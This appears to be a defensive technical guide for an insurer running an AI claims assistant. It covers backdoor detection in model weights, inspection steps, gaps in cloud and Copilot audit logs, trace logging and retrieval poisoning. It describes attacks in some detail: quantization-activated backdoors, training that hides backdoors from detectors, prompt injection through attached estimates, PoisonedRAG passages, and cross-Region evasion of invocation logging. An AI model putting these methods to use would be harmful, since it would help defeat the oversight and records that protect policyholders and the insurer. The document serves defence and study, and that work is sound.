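Quantizing a model after testing can also change its behaviour, because quantization rounds the weights. Rounding to one decimal place, for example, turns the nearly identical weights 0.149 and 0.151 into 0.1 and 0.2. Across billions of weights, such changes can make the model answer differently from the version that passed the test.

An attacker could in principle exploit this, because many different sets of precise weights round to the same coarse ones. The attacker could start with a quantized model that misbehaves, then look for precise weights that behave well but still round to the quantized ones. Tests of the precise model would find nothing wrong, and an honest engineer who quantized the model would activate the harmful behaviour.

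The possibility matters because, as Fogel and colleagues note, model makers usually publish high-precision weights and leave volunteers to produce the quantized files that people run. The insurer should run all its behaviour tests on the exact quantized file it plans to use, with the same inference software and settings.

### Searching for a backdoor without knowing the trigger

Microsoft's scanner needs only the model's files. It relies on three tendencies that the company's researchers saw in backdoored models. When given the special markers from their chat template, the models repeat fragments of the data used to poison them. A trigger draws much of the model's attention and makes the output unusually predictable. Part of a trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor, so the scanner doesn't have to find the whole phrase. The scanner collects text that the model has memorised, scores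 suspicious pieces and returns a ranked list of likely triggers.

The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoored models and flagged none of 13 clean ones, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters, and each backdoor produced a fixed response. Thirteen clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare, because a scanner that wrongly flagged one in five would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of them.

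Microsoft says the scanner works less well when a trigger leads to varied responses, such as different pieces of insecure code. A trigger can also be harder to find when it is a topic rather than a phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor triggered by an obsession with Harry Potter. The researchers had the model write 512 short texts without a prompt to see whether the subject would appear, and only one text was related to Harry Potter. They tested the idea behind the scanner rather than the full scanner, but the result suggests that memorised text may be of little help in finding such triggers.

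Other methods compare a fine-tuned model with the model it came from. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, fine-tuned a small Google model with 270 million parameters to write code. In the backdoored versions, a secret phrase made the model write code that sent its web requests to a different address. A script compared the weights before and after fine-tuning and wrote a one-page list of the words most affected. A large language model then read this list and a short description of what the fine-tuning was meant to change.

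This reviewer flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and 7 of 320 clean ones, and it correctly described the change in all 40. When the description said the new address was intentional, the reviewer flagged only one of the 47. A simple script that read the same page also flagged 40 of the backdoored models, but it flagged 26 of the clean ones. The reviewer missed all 12 models in which the backdoor changed one character of the address. It also missed all 48 backdoored adapters, mainly because they didn't change the part of the model covered by the most useful half of the page.

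In a test that used fewer resources and worked better, Bulut ran the original and fine-tuned models on six ordinary tasks and listed the words that the fine-tuned one had become more likely to write. With this list, the same reviewer found 46 of the 47 backdoored models and 41 of the 48 adapters. Nobody had to know the trigger, because the poisoned training had also made the attacker's address slightly more likely in ordinary answers.

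Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, recovered part of the trigger without running the suspect model. The method measures how strongly the change in the early layers' weights acts on each token in the vocabulary, then compares the result with several clean fine-tunes of the same base model. This comparison is needed because any fine-tuning affects many of the same tokens. For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. It ranked a piece of the trigger first for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models.

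Khilar then simulated an attacker who knows the method. Adding a penalty during training to hide the trace reduced recovery to zero, while the backdoor still worked every time. In these accounts, neither Bulut's method nor Microsoft's scanner was tested in a comparable way, so their detection rates only measure performance against attackers who don't try to evade them.

| Method | What the inspector needs | Backdoored models found | Clean models flagged |
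|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | The model's files | 36 of 41 | 0 of 13 |
| Bulut, from the weights | A trusted base model, clean fine-tunes and a description of the intended change | 40 of 47 | 7 of 320 |
| Bulut, from the outputs | A trusted base model, six example tasks and the same description | 46 of 47 | 1 of 240 |
| Khilar | A trusted base model and about five clean fine-tunes | 14 of 14 | 0 of 6, in a separate test |

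The results in these rows can't be compared directly, because each study made its own backdoors and used different models. Most of the models were also far smaller than those companies use for serious work. Khilar cites a study in which a method for detecting poisoned adapters from their weights had a perfect score at 1.5 billion parameters but scored only 0.65 at 7 billion (0.5 is chance).

Hughes and colleagues did include large models, and assumed that the inspector knew what kind of misbehaviour to look for but had no clean model for comparison. They tried about 24,000 random tokens plus the real trigger on each model and ranked them by how often they caused the behaviour. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, but this result is of limited use because the researchers had put the trigger on the list themselves. More automated searches never recovered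 a planted trigger and instead found strings that made the models misbehave for other reasons. In one model, 97% of random tokens had the same effect as the trigger.

Some scanners can find backdoors but can't confirm that a model is clean. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) describes one that correctly identified four of five backdoored models but rated the fifth "suspicious", the same rating it gave all 17 clean models. Such a tool can help an investigator who already has a reason to doubt a model, but it is no use for deciding which new models to admit.

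When backdoors are rare, most flagged models can be clean even if the test has a low false alarm rate. If one model in 1,000 has a backdoor and a company scans 100,000 models with a test as accurate as Bulut's weight test, the scan would flag about 85 of the 100 backdoored models and about 2,200 clean ones. Fewer than one in 25 flagged models would have a backdoor. A flag therefore justifies a closer look but isn't proof that anyone tampered with the model.

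Inspection also has theoretical limits. Khilar describes mathematical results showing that someone who builds certain networks directly can hide a backdoor from every efficient test of the weights. Those proofs don't straightforwardly cover backdoors installed by poisoning training data, and one researcher argues that such backdoors must leave a trace that an inspector can recover.

The insurer's choice of method depends on who changed the model. If a contractor fine-tuned it, engineers can compare the result with the original, starting with Bulut's output test, which takes few resources. That comparison won't reveal a backdoor already in the downloaded base model, since both versions contain it. To check the base model, they would need a method like Microsoft's that works without a reference model.

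Researchers have also built monitors that track a model's internal activity while it runs. In 2024 MacDiarmid and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of sleeper agents, using no examples of the trigger. The classifiers separated triggered from normal inputs with a score above 0.99 out of 1, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). But a monitor can react only after a trigger arrives, and the models in that test were made in a laboratory.

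### An inspection order

The insurer should start with checks that don't load the model, because they are cheap and can't set anything off. Engineers first copy the files to isolated storage and record their digests, then work through these steps:

| Check | Finding | Action |
|---|---|---|
| List every file and its format | Pickle files or Python scripts | Ask for safetensors and a version that needs no bundled code. Otherwise read the scripts and load the model only in isolation |
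| Compare a GGUF file's length with the end of its weights | Unexplained data | Isolate the file, report it to the hub and examine any computer where someone has used it |
| Compare the template with the maker's original | A change with a known purpose | Have an engineer approve and record it |
| The same comparison | A test for a phrase, followed by a hidden instruction | Reject the model and search for other copies |
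| Load the model on an isolated worker | Attempts to read credentials, start a command shell or contact the internet | Reject the model, delete the worker and replace any credentials it could reach |
| Test the exact file intended for use | Unexpected tool calls or wrong answers | Hold the model and compare it with an earlier version |
| Search for a backdoor | A flag, but no trigger that works | Hold the model and try a different method |
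| The same search | A trigger that reliably causes harmful behaviour | Reject the model and trace everything derived from it |

If someone has already used a model that fails the template check, staff should treat this as a security incident and find out what the model wrote and which tools it called. For a Mir2k model, they should also ask whether anyone ran the command it displayed.

Editing the weights that look suspicious may not repair a backdoored model. When Khilar restored all the weights that the method had examined to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. Hughes and colleagues instead removed parts of their models, which weakened some backdoors but also damaged the models' general ability. One kind of backdoor became stronger after the heaviest cuts. Retraining from a trusted baseline, the same remedy as for a bad dataset, is usually safer.

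A model that passes every check can go into service, but the insurer shouldn't rely on the inspection alone to protect its money. The payment tool can require a person's approval for any payment above a set amount, and it can check the policy's exclusions itself. Neither safeguard depends on the model's weights or template, so a backdoor that the inspection missed could not disable them.

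## Finding out what standard cloud logs leave out

A model that passes every inspection can still approve the wrong claim, and the insurer then has to find out what the model received and what it requested. Cloud platforms keep several kinds of log, some automatically. Most record who used which service and when, but few include the text exchanged between a customer and a model.

### One question in five logs

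Suppose a policyholder types this into the claims assistant: "My garage flooded. Does my policy cover it, and can you pay the attached estimate?" The message reaches a gateway, the insurer's entry point, which checks the policyholder's login and passes the message to the application. The application searches the retrieval store for "flood garage cover" and retrieves three passages of policy wording. It then sends the passages, the standing instructions, the question and the estimate to a model on Amazon Bedrock.

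The model returns a tool call for a payment of $9,200. The application passes the call to the payment tool, which sends the money and returns a receipt number. The application then calls the model again to turn the receipt number into a polite reply.

Five logs could each hold part of this exchange:

| Log | What it would contain | What it would leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Network log | The addresses that connected, the times and the amount of data | All the text, because the connections are encrypted |
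| API audit log | The application's identity, the model's name and the time of both model calls, plus the search if an optional setting is on | The question, the policy passages, the answer and the $9,200 |
| Invocation log | Both prompts, including the three passages, and both responses, including the tool call | The customer's login, the search query and proof that the money moved |
| Application log | Whatever the developers chose to write, perhaps a customer number, a session number and any errors | Everything else |
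| Payment tool's log | The payee, the amount, the time and the receipt number | The question and the policy wording behind the payment |

The invocation log is the most useful of the five for explaining the decision, but cloud providers generally don't keep it unless the customer asks. Joining it to the others also requires a shared reference, such as a request number that every system records. Without one, staff have to match entries by time, which is unreliable when hundreds of people use the assistant at once.

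### Why the logs have gaps

API audit logs were built to show security teams which identity did what in a cloud account. The insurer's application calls Bedrock under its own identity, so the log records requests from 10,000 policyholders as coming from a single caller. The log can show that the application had permission to use the model, but not that one customer's attachment contained an instruction to ignore the flood exclusion.

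Providers also have good reasons to leave text out of their logs. Prompts are long, expensive to store and often full of personal details that don't belong in a log many engineers can read.

Even after a company turns on text logging, its settings can leave out part of the record. Some logging software keeps only a sample of requests to save money. If it keeps 5%, there is a 95% chance that it discarded the record of the flood payment. Other software shortens long fields. A log that stores only the first 1,000 characters of each prompt would miss an instruction on the last page of an estimate. The model's provider also can't see some steps. AWS has no record of what the insurer's bank did, and if the retrieval store belongs to another company, only that company's logs could include the search.

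A harmful exchange can therefore look like a normal one. In the API audit log, the flood payment would appear as two successful calls by the right application to an approved model, just as a legitimate payment would.

In a guide to investigating incidents with CloudTrail, its API audit log, AWS works through a case from September 2025. An intruder stole a web server's temporary credentials, tried and failed to create a new user with them, and then listed the models available in a different AWS Region (a group of data centres). Five minutes later the intruder called one. The log entry records the model's name, 944 input tokens and 126 output tokens. The server had no business reason to use Bedrock, AWS's model service, but its credentials allowed it, so the call succeeded. AWS notes that the prompt and response can't be recovered if invocation logging wasn't already on.

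A failed call may look successful in the logs. Sysdig, a cloud security company, found that after July 2024 some Bedrock calls with invalid settings failed but appeared in CloudTrail without an error code.

### Which Bedrock operations AWS records by default

CloudTrail divides its entries into management events and data events. Management events usually cover changes to a service, such as creating an agent, and AWS records them by default. Data events usually cover everyday use, such as reading a file. AWS records those only if the customer selects them, and charges extra.

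An insurer that calls Amazon Bedrock models with InvokeModel, the basic command, or Converse, a newer one, gets a CloudTrail entry for every call without changing a setting. AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail* lists both commands as management events, which CloudTrail logs by default, and its sample InvokeModel entry is marked as one. Prowler's *CloudTrail logs Amazon Bedrock API calls for security auditing*, which describes a check in a security scanner, states that management events don't capture InvokeModel, but AWS is the authority on its own logs.

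That entry identifies the caller, its network address, the time and the model. The sample has no prompt, and its response field is empty.

Most other steps in an AI application need data events:

| Operation | CloudTrail event | On by default? |
|---|---|---|
| Call a model with InvokeModel or Converse | Management | Yes |
| Call a model over a live two-way connection | Data | No |
| Search a knowledge base, AWS's managed retrieval store | Data | No |
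| Run a Bedrock agent or a flow (a preset series of steps) | Data | No |
| Check text with a guardrail, AWS's content filter | Data | No |
| Call a tool through AWS's AgentCore gateway | Data | No |
| Change the settings for invocation logging | Management | Yes |

With the default settings, the logs would therefore contain two entries for the flood question's model calls and none for the search that supplied the policy wording.

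It is easy to turn on only some data events by mistake. AWS describes a sample command in its documentation as logging all Bedrock data events, but the command selects only agents, knowledge bases, flows and guardrails. An engineer who copied it would miss events for other resource types listed on the same page, including stored prompts and inline agents (which an application defines at runtime).

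Data events also contain less than an auditor might expect from their names. AWS's *Monitoring and observability*, a guide for its Amazon Quick product, uses the entries for knowledge base searches to count the searches and detect those that AWS refused. An auditor shouldn't assume that the entries also contain the text of the query. For tool calls, AWS's *Understanding Gateway CloudTrail Events* shows that an entry names the tool but, for security, replaces its arguments and result with "REDACTED". The insurer could see that the assistant had called the payment tool, but would have to get the amount from another log. The entry does contain the IDs of the requests that the gateway made next, which would help staff find the matching record.

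Guardrail entries contain slightly more information about content. AWS's sample entry records that the filter blocked an email address and some violent text, but doesn't reproduce either one. If several guardrails checked the same text, the entry doesn't record which one produced each finding.

Knowledge bases have a separate log, which the customer has to set up. According to AWS's *Monitor knowledge bases using CloudWatch Logs*, the log tracks each document as the system adds, updates or deletes it. It could show that someone replaced the flood wording on Tuesday, but not whether the assistant read the old or the new version on Wednesday.

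Duplicate entries can also mislead an investigator. When a model streams its answer, CloudTrail writes one entry for the call and another when the answer ends. If the customer also records Bedrock data events, CloudTrail writes a copy of each, making four entries for one call. AWS advises counting only entries of the type AwsApiCall.

### Settings that can lose the text

Invocation logging is Bedrock's record of prompts and responses. AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3* confirms that it is off by default and that the customer must turn it on separately in each account and Region. A CloudTrail trail created in the AWS console, by contrast, covers every Region by default. An insurer with three accounts that each use four Regions has 12 invocation log settings to check. In AWS's stolen-credentials case, the intruder moved from one Region to another, so text logging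 in the first Region alone would have recorded nothing.

A Bedrock log entry holds up to 100 KB of input and 100 KB of output, or roughly 17,000 words of plain English each. Bedrock saves anything larger as a separate file in S3, AWS's storage service. A customer can send the log to CloudWatch, a service for searching logs, without naming an S3 location, but CloudWatch alone doesn't support large inputs. Without that location, the insurer could have every short question on record but not the text of a 60-page policy dispute.

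When an application uses Converse, Bedrock logs attached images and documents only if the customer has turned on both S3 delivery and image logging. The policyholder's repair estimate is an attachment, and it might contain an injected instruction. An engineer who enabled only text logging could later find the question and the wrong answer in the log, but not the file that caused the error.

Each entry also identifies the caller, which again is the application rather than the policyholder. The application can add tags, such as a session number, in a field called requestMetadata. AWS fills in every other field automatically but omits this one unless the application's developers supply it.

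The log holds the request that the application sent. If the server applies a chat template after logging that request, an instruction hidden in the template will reach the model but won't appear in the log.

### A second endpoint with different logs

Applications reach Bedrock through an endpoint, a web address that accepts requests. The defaults described so far apply to the bedrock-runtime endpoint. In December 2025 AWS introduced another, now called bedrock-mantle, to let customers move applications written for OpenAI's service to Bedrock with few changes.

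AWS's *Monitor bedrock-mantle API calls using CloudTrail* classifies model calls on bedrock-mantle as data events, which CloudTrail doesn't record by default. Invocation logging doesn't currently cover this endpoint. An insurer that used the endpoint with the default settings would have no entry for the flood question in either log. Prowler's statement about management events would be correct for this endpoint.

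Even with data events turned on, a saved search or alert that looks for the usual Bedrock source name will miss them, because their entries carry a different one.

A user on re:Post, AWS's question-and-answer site, asked about bedrock-mantle activity that was missing from the invocation log. A reply confirmed that these calls bypass invocation logging and suggested CloudTrail, where they "should still appear". According to AWS's documentation, however, they appear there only after the customer selects data events.

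Many customers may be using bedrock-mantle because AWS used to recommend it to newcomers. AWS's *Document history for the Amazon Bedrock User Guide* shows that the recommendation changed to bedrock-runtime on 15 August 2026. Existing applications still work and don't have to move. Some can't easily move, because only bedrock-mantle offers web search and other tools that run on AWS's side, according to AWS's *Endpoints supported by Amazon Bedrock*. An investigator would most want records of these tools being used, because they let a model act by itself.

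### Defaults on Azure and Google Cloud

Microsoft lists four kinds of diagnostic log for the Azure service that hosts OpenAI's models: audit, request and response, request usage, and trace. Trend Micro's *Enable Diagnostic Logs for OpenAI Service Instances* states that they are off by default. An insurer that kept Azure's default settings would therefore have less logged than one using bedrock-runtime, which at least records each call.

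A log named "request and response" may not contain the text of either. Journey of the Geek's *Generative AI in Azure for the Generalist*, a practitioner's blog post, describes how to record prompts and responses through API Management, a Microsoft gateway that a company can put in front of its models. An engineer has to turn the feature on separately for the gateway and for the particular model service behind it. A program with its own key to the model could bypass the gateway, which then wouldn't record the program's prompts or the model's responses.

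Google Cloud has traditionally divided its audit logs much as AWS does. As of 2025, it always recorded administrative changes, but for most services it recorded the reading and use of data only after the customer enabled Data Access logs. Customers could also set its Vertex AI platform to save prompts and responses, and could choose what share to keep. A company that kept 10% to save money would probably have no record of the prompt and response behind any particular complaint.

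None of the three providers has kept the full text of a conversation in the customer's logs by default. But the products change often, as Bedrock's two endpoints show, so a company should test its own settings instead of relying on a comparison like this one.

### The gap in Microsoft 365 Copilot's audit log

A log can also omit something its maker says it records. When a user asks Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office software, to summarise a file, the audit log normally shows that Copilot opened the file for that user. While testing Copilot on 4 July 2025, Zack Korman of Pistachio, a security training company, found that this record did not appear if the user asked Copilot to summarise the file without linking to it.

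Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You* describes the log as empty in such cases. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) reports instead that the log recorded the conversation but omitted the file's name. Either way, a search for everyone who had opened a confidential file would have missed this user. An employee could have exploited the gap before leaving for a competitor. It could also occur by accident, since Korman wasn't looking for a flaw and noticed it only because the log seemed unreliable.

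Korman reported the problem to Microsoft the same day and saw Copilot's behaviour change by 10 July. Microsoft rated the flaw "important", one step below "critical", and told Korman that a full fix would arrive on 17 August. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218* gives the same date. Korman later learned that Michael Bargury, of the security company Zenity, had reported the same behaviour to Microsoft a year earlier.

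Microsoft did not give the flaw a CVE number, the public identifier security teams use to track known flaws. It said it issues these numbers when customers have to act, and this fix would reach Copilot automatically. On 14 August it told Korman that it had no plans to inform customers. Korman accepted that refusing a number fit Microsoft's policy for flaws rated "important", but argued that companies needed to know their existing logs might be incomplete.

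Korman is right about the logs. An automatic fix protects later entries, but a hospital that relied on the log in June to show who had read a patient's file would still have a faulty record. The hospital couldn't find the missing entries by reading the log, though it might have found some by comparing the log with stored conversations, if it had kept them. Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365* explains that Microsoft deliberately keeps the text of prompts out of the audit log, and investigators get it through a separate legal search tool, Purview eDiscovery.

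Datadog Security Labs found a similar flaw in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents. Some changes to agents produced no log entries, even though Microsoft's documentation listed them as recorded.

### Patterns in AI incidents at AWS

The US standards agency NIST (2026) invited Robert Saul to speak at a workshop on AI incidents in May. Saul runs the AWS team that helps customers respond to security incidents on their side of the shared responsibility model. His slides, *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems* (Saul, 2026), describe three areas where customers tend to be unprepared.

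The first concerns identities that belong to software, such as service accounts and API keys. AI systems create many of these, and companies often leave them out of the inventories they use in an emergency. If someone steals the claims assistant's key, staff may not know what else it gives access to, or which business service will stop when they cancel it.

Customers also lack records specific to AI. Saul's examples are prompts and responses, model version history, access to training data, searches of a retrieval store, and the steps an agent took. According to one slide, evidence that nobody collected before an incident "does not exist". AWS's documentation is consistent with Saul's account, since several of these records are off by default in AWS products.

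Finally, customers improvise when they try to contain an incident, and can do more damage than the attacker. For example, shutting down an agent halfway through a task may corrupt other systems or destroy evidence.

The slides don't include the number of incidents Saul's team based this on, or how often each problem occurred. AWS also earns money from the logging it recommends. But the team sees incidents at many companies, and the shortage of prompt records is plausible given Bedrock's defaults.

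Saul recommends a reference card that lists, for each business function, the questions an investigator would ask, the log that should hold the answers and the search to run. The insurer's card might match claim payments with the question "Which policy wording did the model see?", the invocation log in the production account and a search by request number. If staff can't name a log for a question, they have found a gap. Saul also advises keeping logs for at least as long as the company usually takes to notice a problem. The insurer took a week to spot the flood payment, so a log deleted after three days would already have been gone.

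### The marked-request test

The insurer can find gaps in its logs by sending a harmless request that contains a unique marker, such as "audit-7Q4K", and looking for the marker in every log. The test should run in the production system, because a development account may have different settings. Staff create a test policy and let the assistant pay $1 to an account the insurer owns.

Engineers should put a different marker in the question, a policy document, the attached estimate and the payment reference, because each can go missing from the logs separately. They should also note the exact time and the request number.

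Once the logs have had time to arrive, they search all five. CloudTrail won't contain the markers from the text, so they search it for the request ID instead. They should also search for something they know is present, such as yesterday's test, to check that the search works. Bedrock stores its logs in S3 as compressed files, and a search that can't read them will find nothing even when the record is complete.

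Suppose the insurer had turned on invocation logging for text only, in one Region, and sent it to CloudWatch without an S3 location. It had also turned on data events for its knowledge base. The results might look like this:

| Test | Result | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Marked question | In the invocation log | The customer's login |
| Marked policy document | In the invocation log, as part of the prompt | The search query and the document's version |
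| Marked estimate | Not found | The whole attachment |
| Question longer than 100 KB | Call recorded without its full text | The prompt |
| Same question in another Region | In CloudTrail only | The prompt and response |
| Same question through bedrock-mantle | Not found | Everything |
| Marked payment | In the payment tool's log | Any link to the conversation |

Another request should be designed to fail, for instance by asking for an invalid setting. If its log entry looks successful, as in Sysdig's case, staff will know not to rely on that field. Testers should also vary the wording of ordinary requests. The Copilot flaw affected only some requests, so a test that always used the same question could have missed it.

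Staff can close some of these gaps in the settings by adding an S3 location, turning on image logging and enabling invocation logging in the remaining Regions. No Bedrock setting supplies the customer's login, the search query or the document's version, so the insurer's application has to record them.

The insurer then needs to know if anyone undoes these changes. Elastic's detection rule *AWS Bedrock Model Invocation Logging Disabled or Modified* checks CloudTrail for commands that delete or overwrite the logging configuration. An intruder could overwrite it to send the log to a place the insurer doesn't monitor, which is harder to notice than deletion because logging still appears to be on. Elastic advises checking that the new destination belongs to the company and that the person who made the change had a reason to. CloudTrail records both commands by default because they are management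 events.

An alert on settings can't catch every loss. If a developer moves the assistant to bedrock-mantle, the text stops arriving even though the logging configuration hasn't changed. To catch this, the insurer can have a program send a marked question, with no payment attached, through the live application every hour and alert a person if the marker doesn't reach the invocation log. The insurer can also compare each day's count of model calls in CloudTrail with the count of entries in the invocation log. If CloudTrail has 4,000 calls and the invocation log has 3,100 entries, staff should look for the other 900 before an investigator needs them.

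## Recording prompts, retrieval queries and tool calls

The insurer's own application has to record whatever the cloud logs can't supply. For any payment, an investigator should be able to find out which model was used, what input it received, which tool calls it issued and what happened next.

Developers usually keep this information as a trace, which links the records of each step taken to answer one request. Each record is called a span. The gateway gives the claimant's message a trace identifier, and every later component copies the identifier into its own span, so staff can find the whole exchange with one search.

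Each span should also record which span started it, because clocks on different computers disagree. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) lists inconsistent clocks among the technical obstacles to reporting incidents. The researchers drew on 23 experts to work out what a report on a compromised AI agent should contain, and much of their list applies to everyday logging.

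### The record of one request

The most important item to record for the model is the full prompt, exactly as the application assembled it. Keeping the parts separately isn't enough, because an application may cut text when a prompt exceeds the model's limit. The search could then find the flood exclusion without the model ever receiving it. The record should also include the raw response, because the model may not produce it again.

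EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let a malicious email make the assistant reveal private data. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) points out that the public advisories explain what happened but not why Copilot followed the email's hidden commands. It may have failed to distinguish them from a user's request, or identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. To tell which happened, an investigator would need the email as Copilot received it, any intermediate prompts, the outputs and any reasoning the model wrote down. Written reasoning is imperfect evidence because it doesn't always match how a model reached its answer.

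The model's entry also needs the settings, such as temperature (which controls how random the word choice is), and the versions of the standing instructions and chat template. If the insurer runs the model itself, the server can add the digest of the files it loaded. On a managed service, the insurer usually has to rely on the model name that the service reports.

The search needs its own log entry. The entry should record the query as sent, because applications often rewrite a customer's question before searching. It should also record any filters, because a filter set to the wrong product would return genuine wording from someone else's policy. The results also depend on the index version and the embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers so that the store can find passages with similar meanings, so the entry should identify both. For each passage returned, the application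 should save the text, its digest and its relevance score.

For each tool call, the insurer should record the arguments, the result, the identity used to make the call and the decision to permit it. Pustozerova and colleagues want to know whether an agent acted with a particular user's permissions or under its own identity, and how much freedom it had at the time. A payment approved by an employee needs a different investigation from one the assistant made alone.

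The log should also record the tool's effect, because a payment tool can return "success" an hour before the bank rejects the transfer. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping details of a tool's state before, during and after its use. They also note that a tool's description can contain an injected instruction, so the record should include the descriptions of all available tools, even those the model didn't use.

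Some assistants have a memory, a set of notes they keep between conversations. A false note can influence a decision weeks after someone planted it. The log should therefore record each change to the memory with the old text, the new text and the trace of the interaction that caused it.

With invented values and shortened digests, the record of the flood payment might look like this:

| Part | Entry |
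|---|---|
| Request | Trace 7f3a, session 5521, policyholder 20418, 12 October 2026, 10:14:07 UTC. Question c19e…, attached estimate 40d7… |
| Search | "flood garage cover", home policies only. Index version 88, embedding model E3 |
| Passages | Flood cover, part 2 (a6f0…, score 0.91). Outbuildings, part 1 (3be4…, 0.88). Making a claim, part 4 (d852…, 0.84) |
| First model call | Prompt 91bc…, response 6e03…. Standing instructions version 14, tool descriptions version 9, temperature 0. Service reported claims-assistant 7. Model digest and chat template version unavailable |
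| Permission | Payment rule 5 allows automatic payments up to $10,000. No human approval |
| Payment | $9,200 to the account ending 3317. Identity claims-prod, acting for policyholder 20418. Receipt 88213 |
| Effect | Bank confirmed the transfer at 10:16:40 |
| Memory | Added "garage flood claim paid" to the customer's notes. Notes before 0f2d…, after b77a… |
| Second model call | Prompt 2c5e…, reply e910… |

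The record is short because the long texts are stored separately, where staff can look them up by digest. Its entry for the model's digest is "unavailable" because a blank could also mean that logging had failed.

If the application pays first and logs afterwards, a crash between the two steps leaves a payment with no record to explain it. The payment tool should therefore block each payment until the arguments and the permission decision are in storage.

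### How published field lists compare

CoSAI's incident response framework of October 2025 lists 12 attributes for monitoring AI systems. The list includes the prompt, the response, the model's name and version, the documents retrieved, the tools called, the identity responsible and a trace or session identifier, but no digest. Other attributes, such as response time and the model's confidence score, are more useful for detecting problems than for explaining a particular decision.

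OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, defines common formats for traces so that software from different companies can produce and read them. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* has fields for model calls, searches and tool calls. Many fields that an investigator would want are optional, and software that follows the conventions should leave out prompts and responses unless the customer asks for them.

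| Item | CoSAI's 12 attributes | OpenTelemetry |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and response | Listed | Optional, off by default |
| Model name | Listed, with version | Separate fields for the model requested and the model that answered |
| Model digest | Not listed | No standard field |
| Settings such as temperature | Not listed | Recommended |
| Search query | Not listed | Optional |
| Retrieved documents | Listed | Optional, with at least an ID and a score |
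| Tool arguments and results | Tool calls listed | Optional |
| Permission decision | Not listed | No standard field |
| Trace identifier | Listed | Part of every trace |

CoSAI covers some of the missing items elsewhere in its framework. It advises companies to keep versions of their standing instructions, log authorisation events and save the parameters of each model call. It also recommends tracking which user inputs later become training data. If the insurer fine-tunes its next model on old conversations, a malicious message in one of them could affect the new model's weights as well as the original reply. The trace identifier can label the source of each conversation in the training data.

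With OpenTelemetry's defaults, the trace of the flood payment would show two model calls, their timing and token counts, and the name of the payment tool, but not the amount, the query or the policy wording. An engineer who installed tracing could see a diagram of every request and still lack much the same information that is missing from CloudTrail.

OpenTelemetry leaves the text out for much the same reasons as the cloud providers, mainly its size and sensitivity. For production systems with sensitive or high-volume data, it recommends storing the content elsewhere and putting only a reference to it in the trace. The insurer's record does this and adds the digests that the standard lacks.

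The conventions are also unfinished. According to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), the project moved them to their own repository in June 2026, and they still had no official release on 21 August. They now cover memory operations too. The documentation for Latitude, a monitoring product, describes memory fields for the search query, the number of records affected and their content, which allows comparisons between versions.

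Field names can change before a release. For example, the attribute list in OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* shows that "gen_ai.provider.name" has replaced "gen_ai.system". A saved search for the old name would miss every newer record without producing an error. Each trace should therefore include the version of the conventions it uses. Alternatively, the collector, which gathers traces and forwards them to storage, can convert different versions to one format, as Honeycomb's *OpenTelemetry Collector Configuration for LLM Observability* (2026) describes.

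More providers are starting to supply traces themselves. *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* (Smith, 2026) reports that Anthropic added trace export to its Claude Platform as a public beta in October 2026. Such exports omit what happens inside the insurer's own application, because the provider can't see it. Wang says a gateway, similarly, can observe only the traffic that passes through it. The insurer's developers still have to add spans for the policy search and the payment.

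### Why a document's name isn't enough

Attackers can change a model's answers by adding a few passages to its retrieval store. Zou and colleagues demonstrated this in a 2024 experiment called PoisonedRAG. For each question they targeted, they chose a wrong answer and wrote five passages that supported it and resembled the question closely enough to rank highly in a search. They added these passages to databases containing millions of genuine ones. When someone asked a targeted question, the system gave the chosen wrong answer about 90% of the time.

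In 2025 Baolei Zhang and colleagues reported CorruptRAG, an attack that needs only one added passage per question. CoSAI's framework includes response plans for poisoned retrieval stores and for similar attacks on an agent's memory.

These attackers needed to know roughly what users would ask and be able to add text to the store. Both conditions are plausible for an insurer, since customers ask predictable questions about floods and suppliers or brokers may be able to submit documents. Tests on other questions would probably not detect the added passages, which are designed to appear only in searches for the questions the attackers chose.

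OpenTelemetry's minimum entry for a retrieved document, an ID and a score (e.g. "doc_456, score 0.87"), would be poor evidence of such an attack. If the attacker has since deleted the document, the ID no longer matches anything. If the attacker edited a genuine document and later restored it, the ID points to harmless text that the model never received. Routine maintenance can also make an ID point to the wrong text, because rebuilding an index may split documents at different points and give an old ID to a new passage.

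A digest would show that a passage had changed, but not how, so the insurer also needs the text. It needs to keep only one copy of each version, however many customers' searches return it. The log of documents added to the store can then show who supplied that version.

Recording the passages that narrowly missed selection is also useful. In PoisonedRAG, five false passages could fill all the places in the prompt and push out the genuine ones. If the insurer's system gives the model three passages, the application could save the IDs, digests and scores of the next ten in less than a kilobyte. An investigator could then see that the flood exclusion came fourth, behind a passage that first appeared that week.

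### Patterns across sessions

Some attacks are visible only when staff compare many requests. Suppose an instruction hidden in a repair estimate works once in 50 attempts. Someone who submits 100 estimates under different names has about an 87% chance of being paid at least once (1 − 0.98^100). Viewed individually, each attempt looks like a routine refusal or approval. A search for estimates with the same hidden sentence, or for claims that pay into the same bank account, would connect the attempts.

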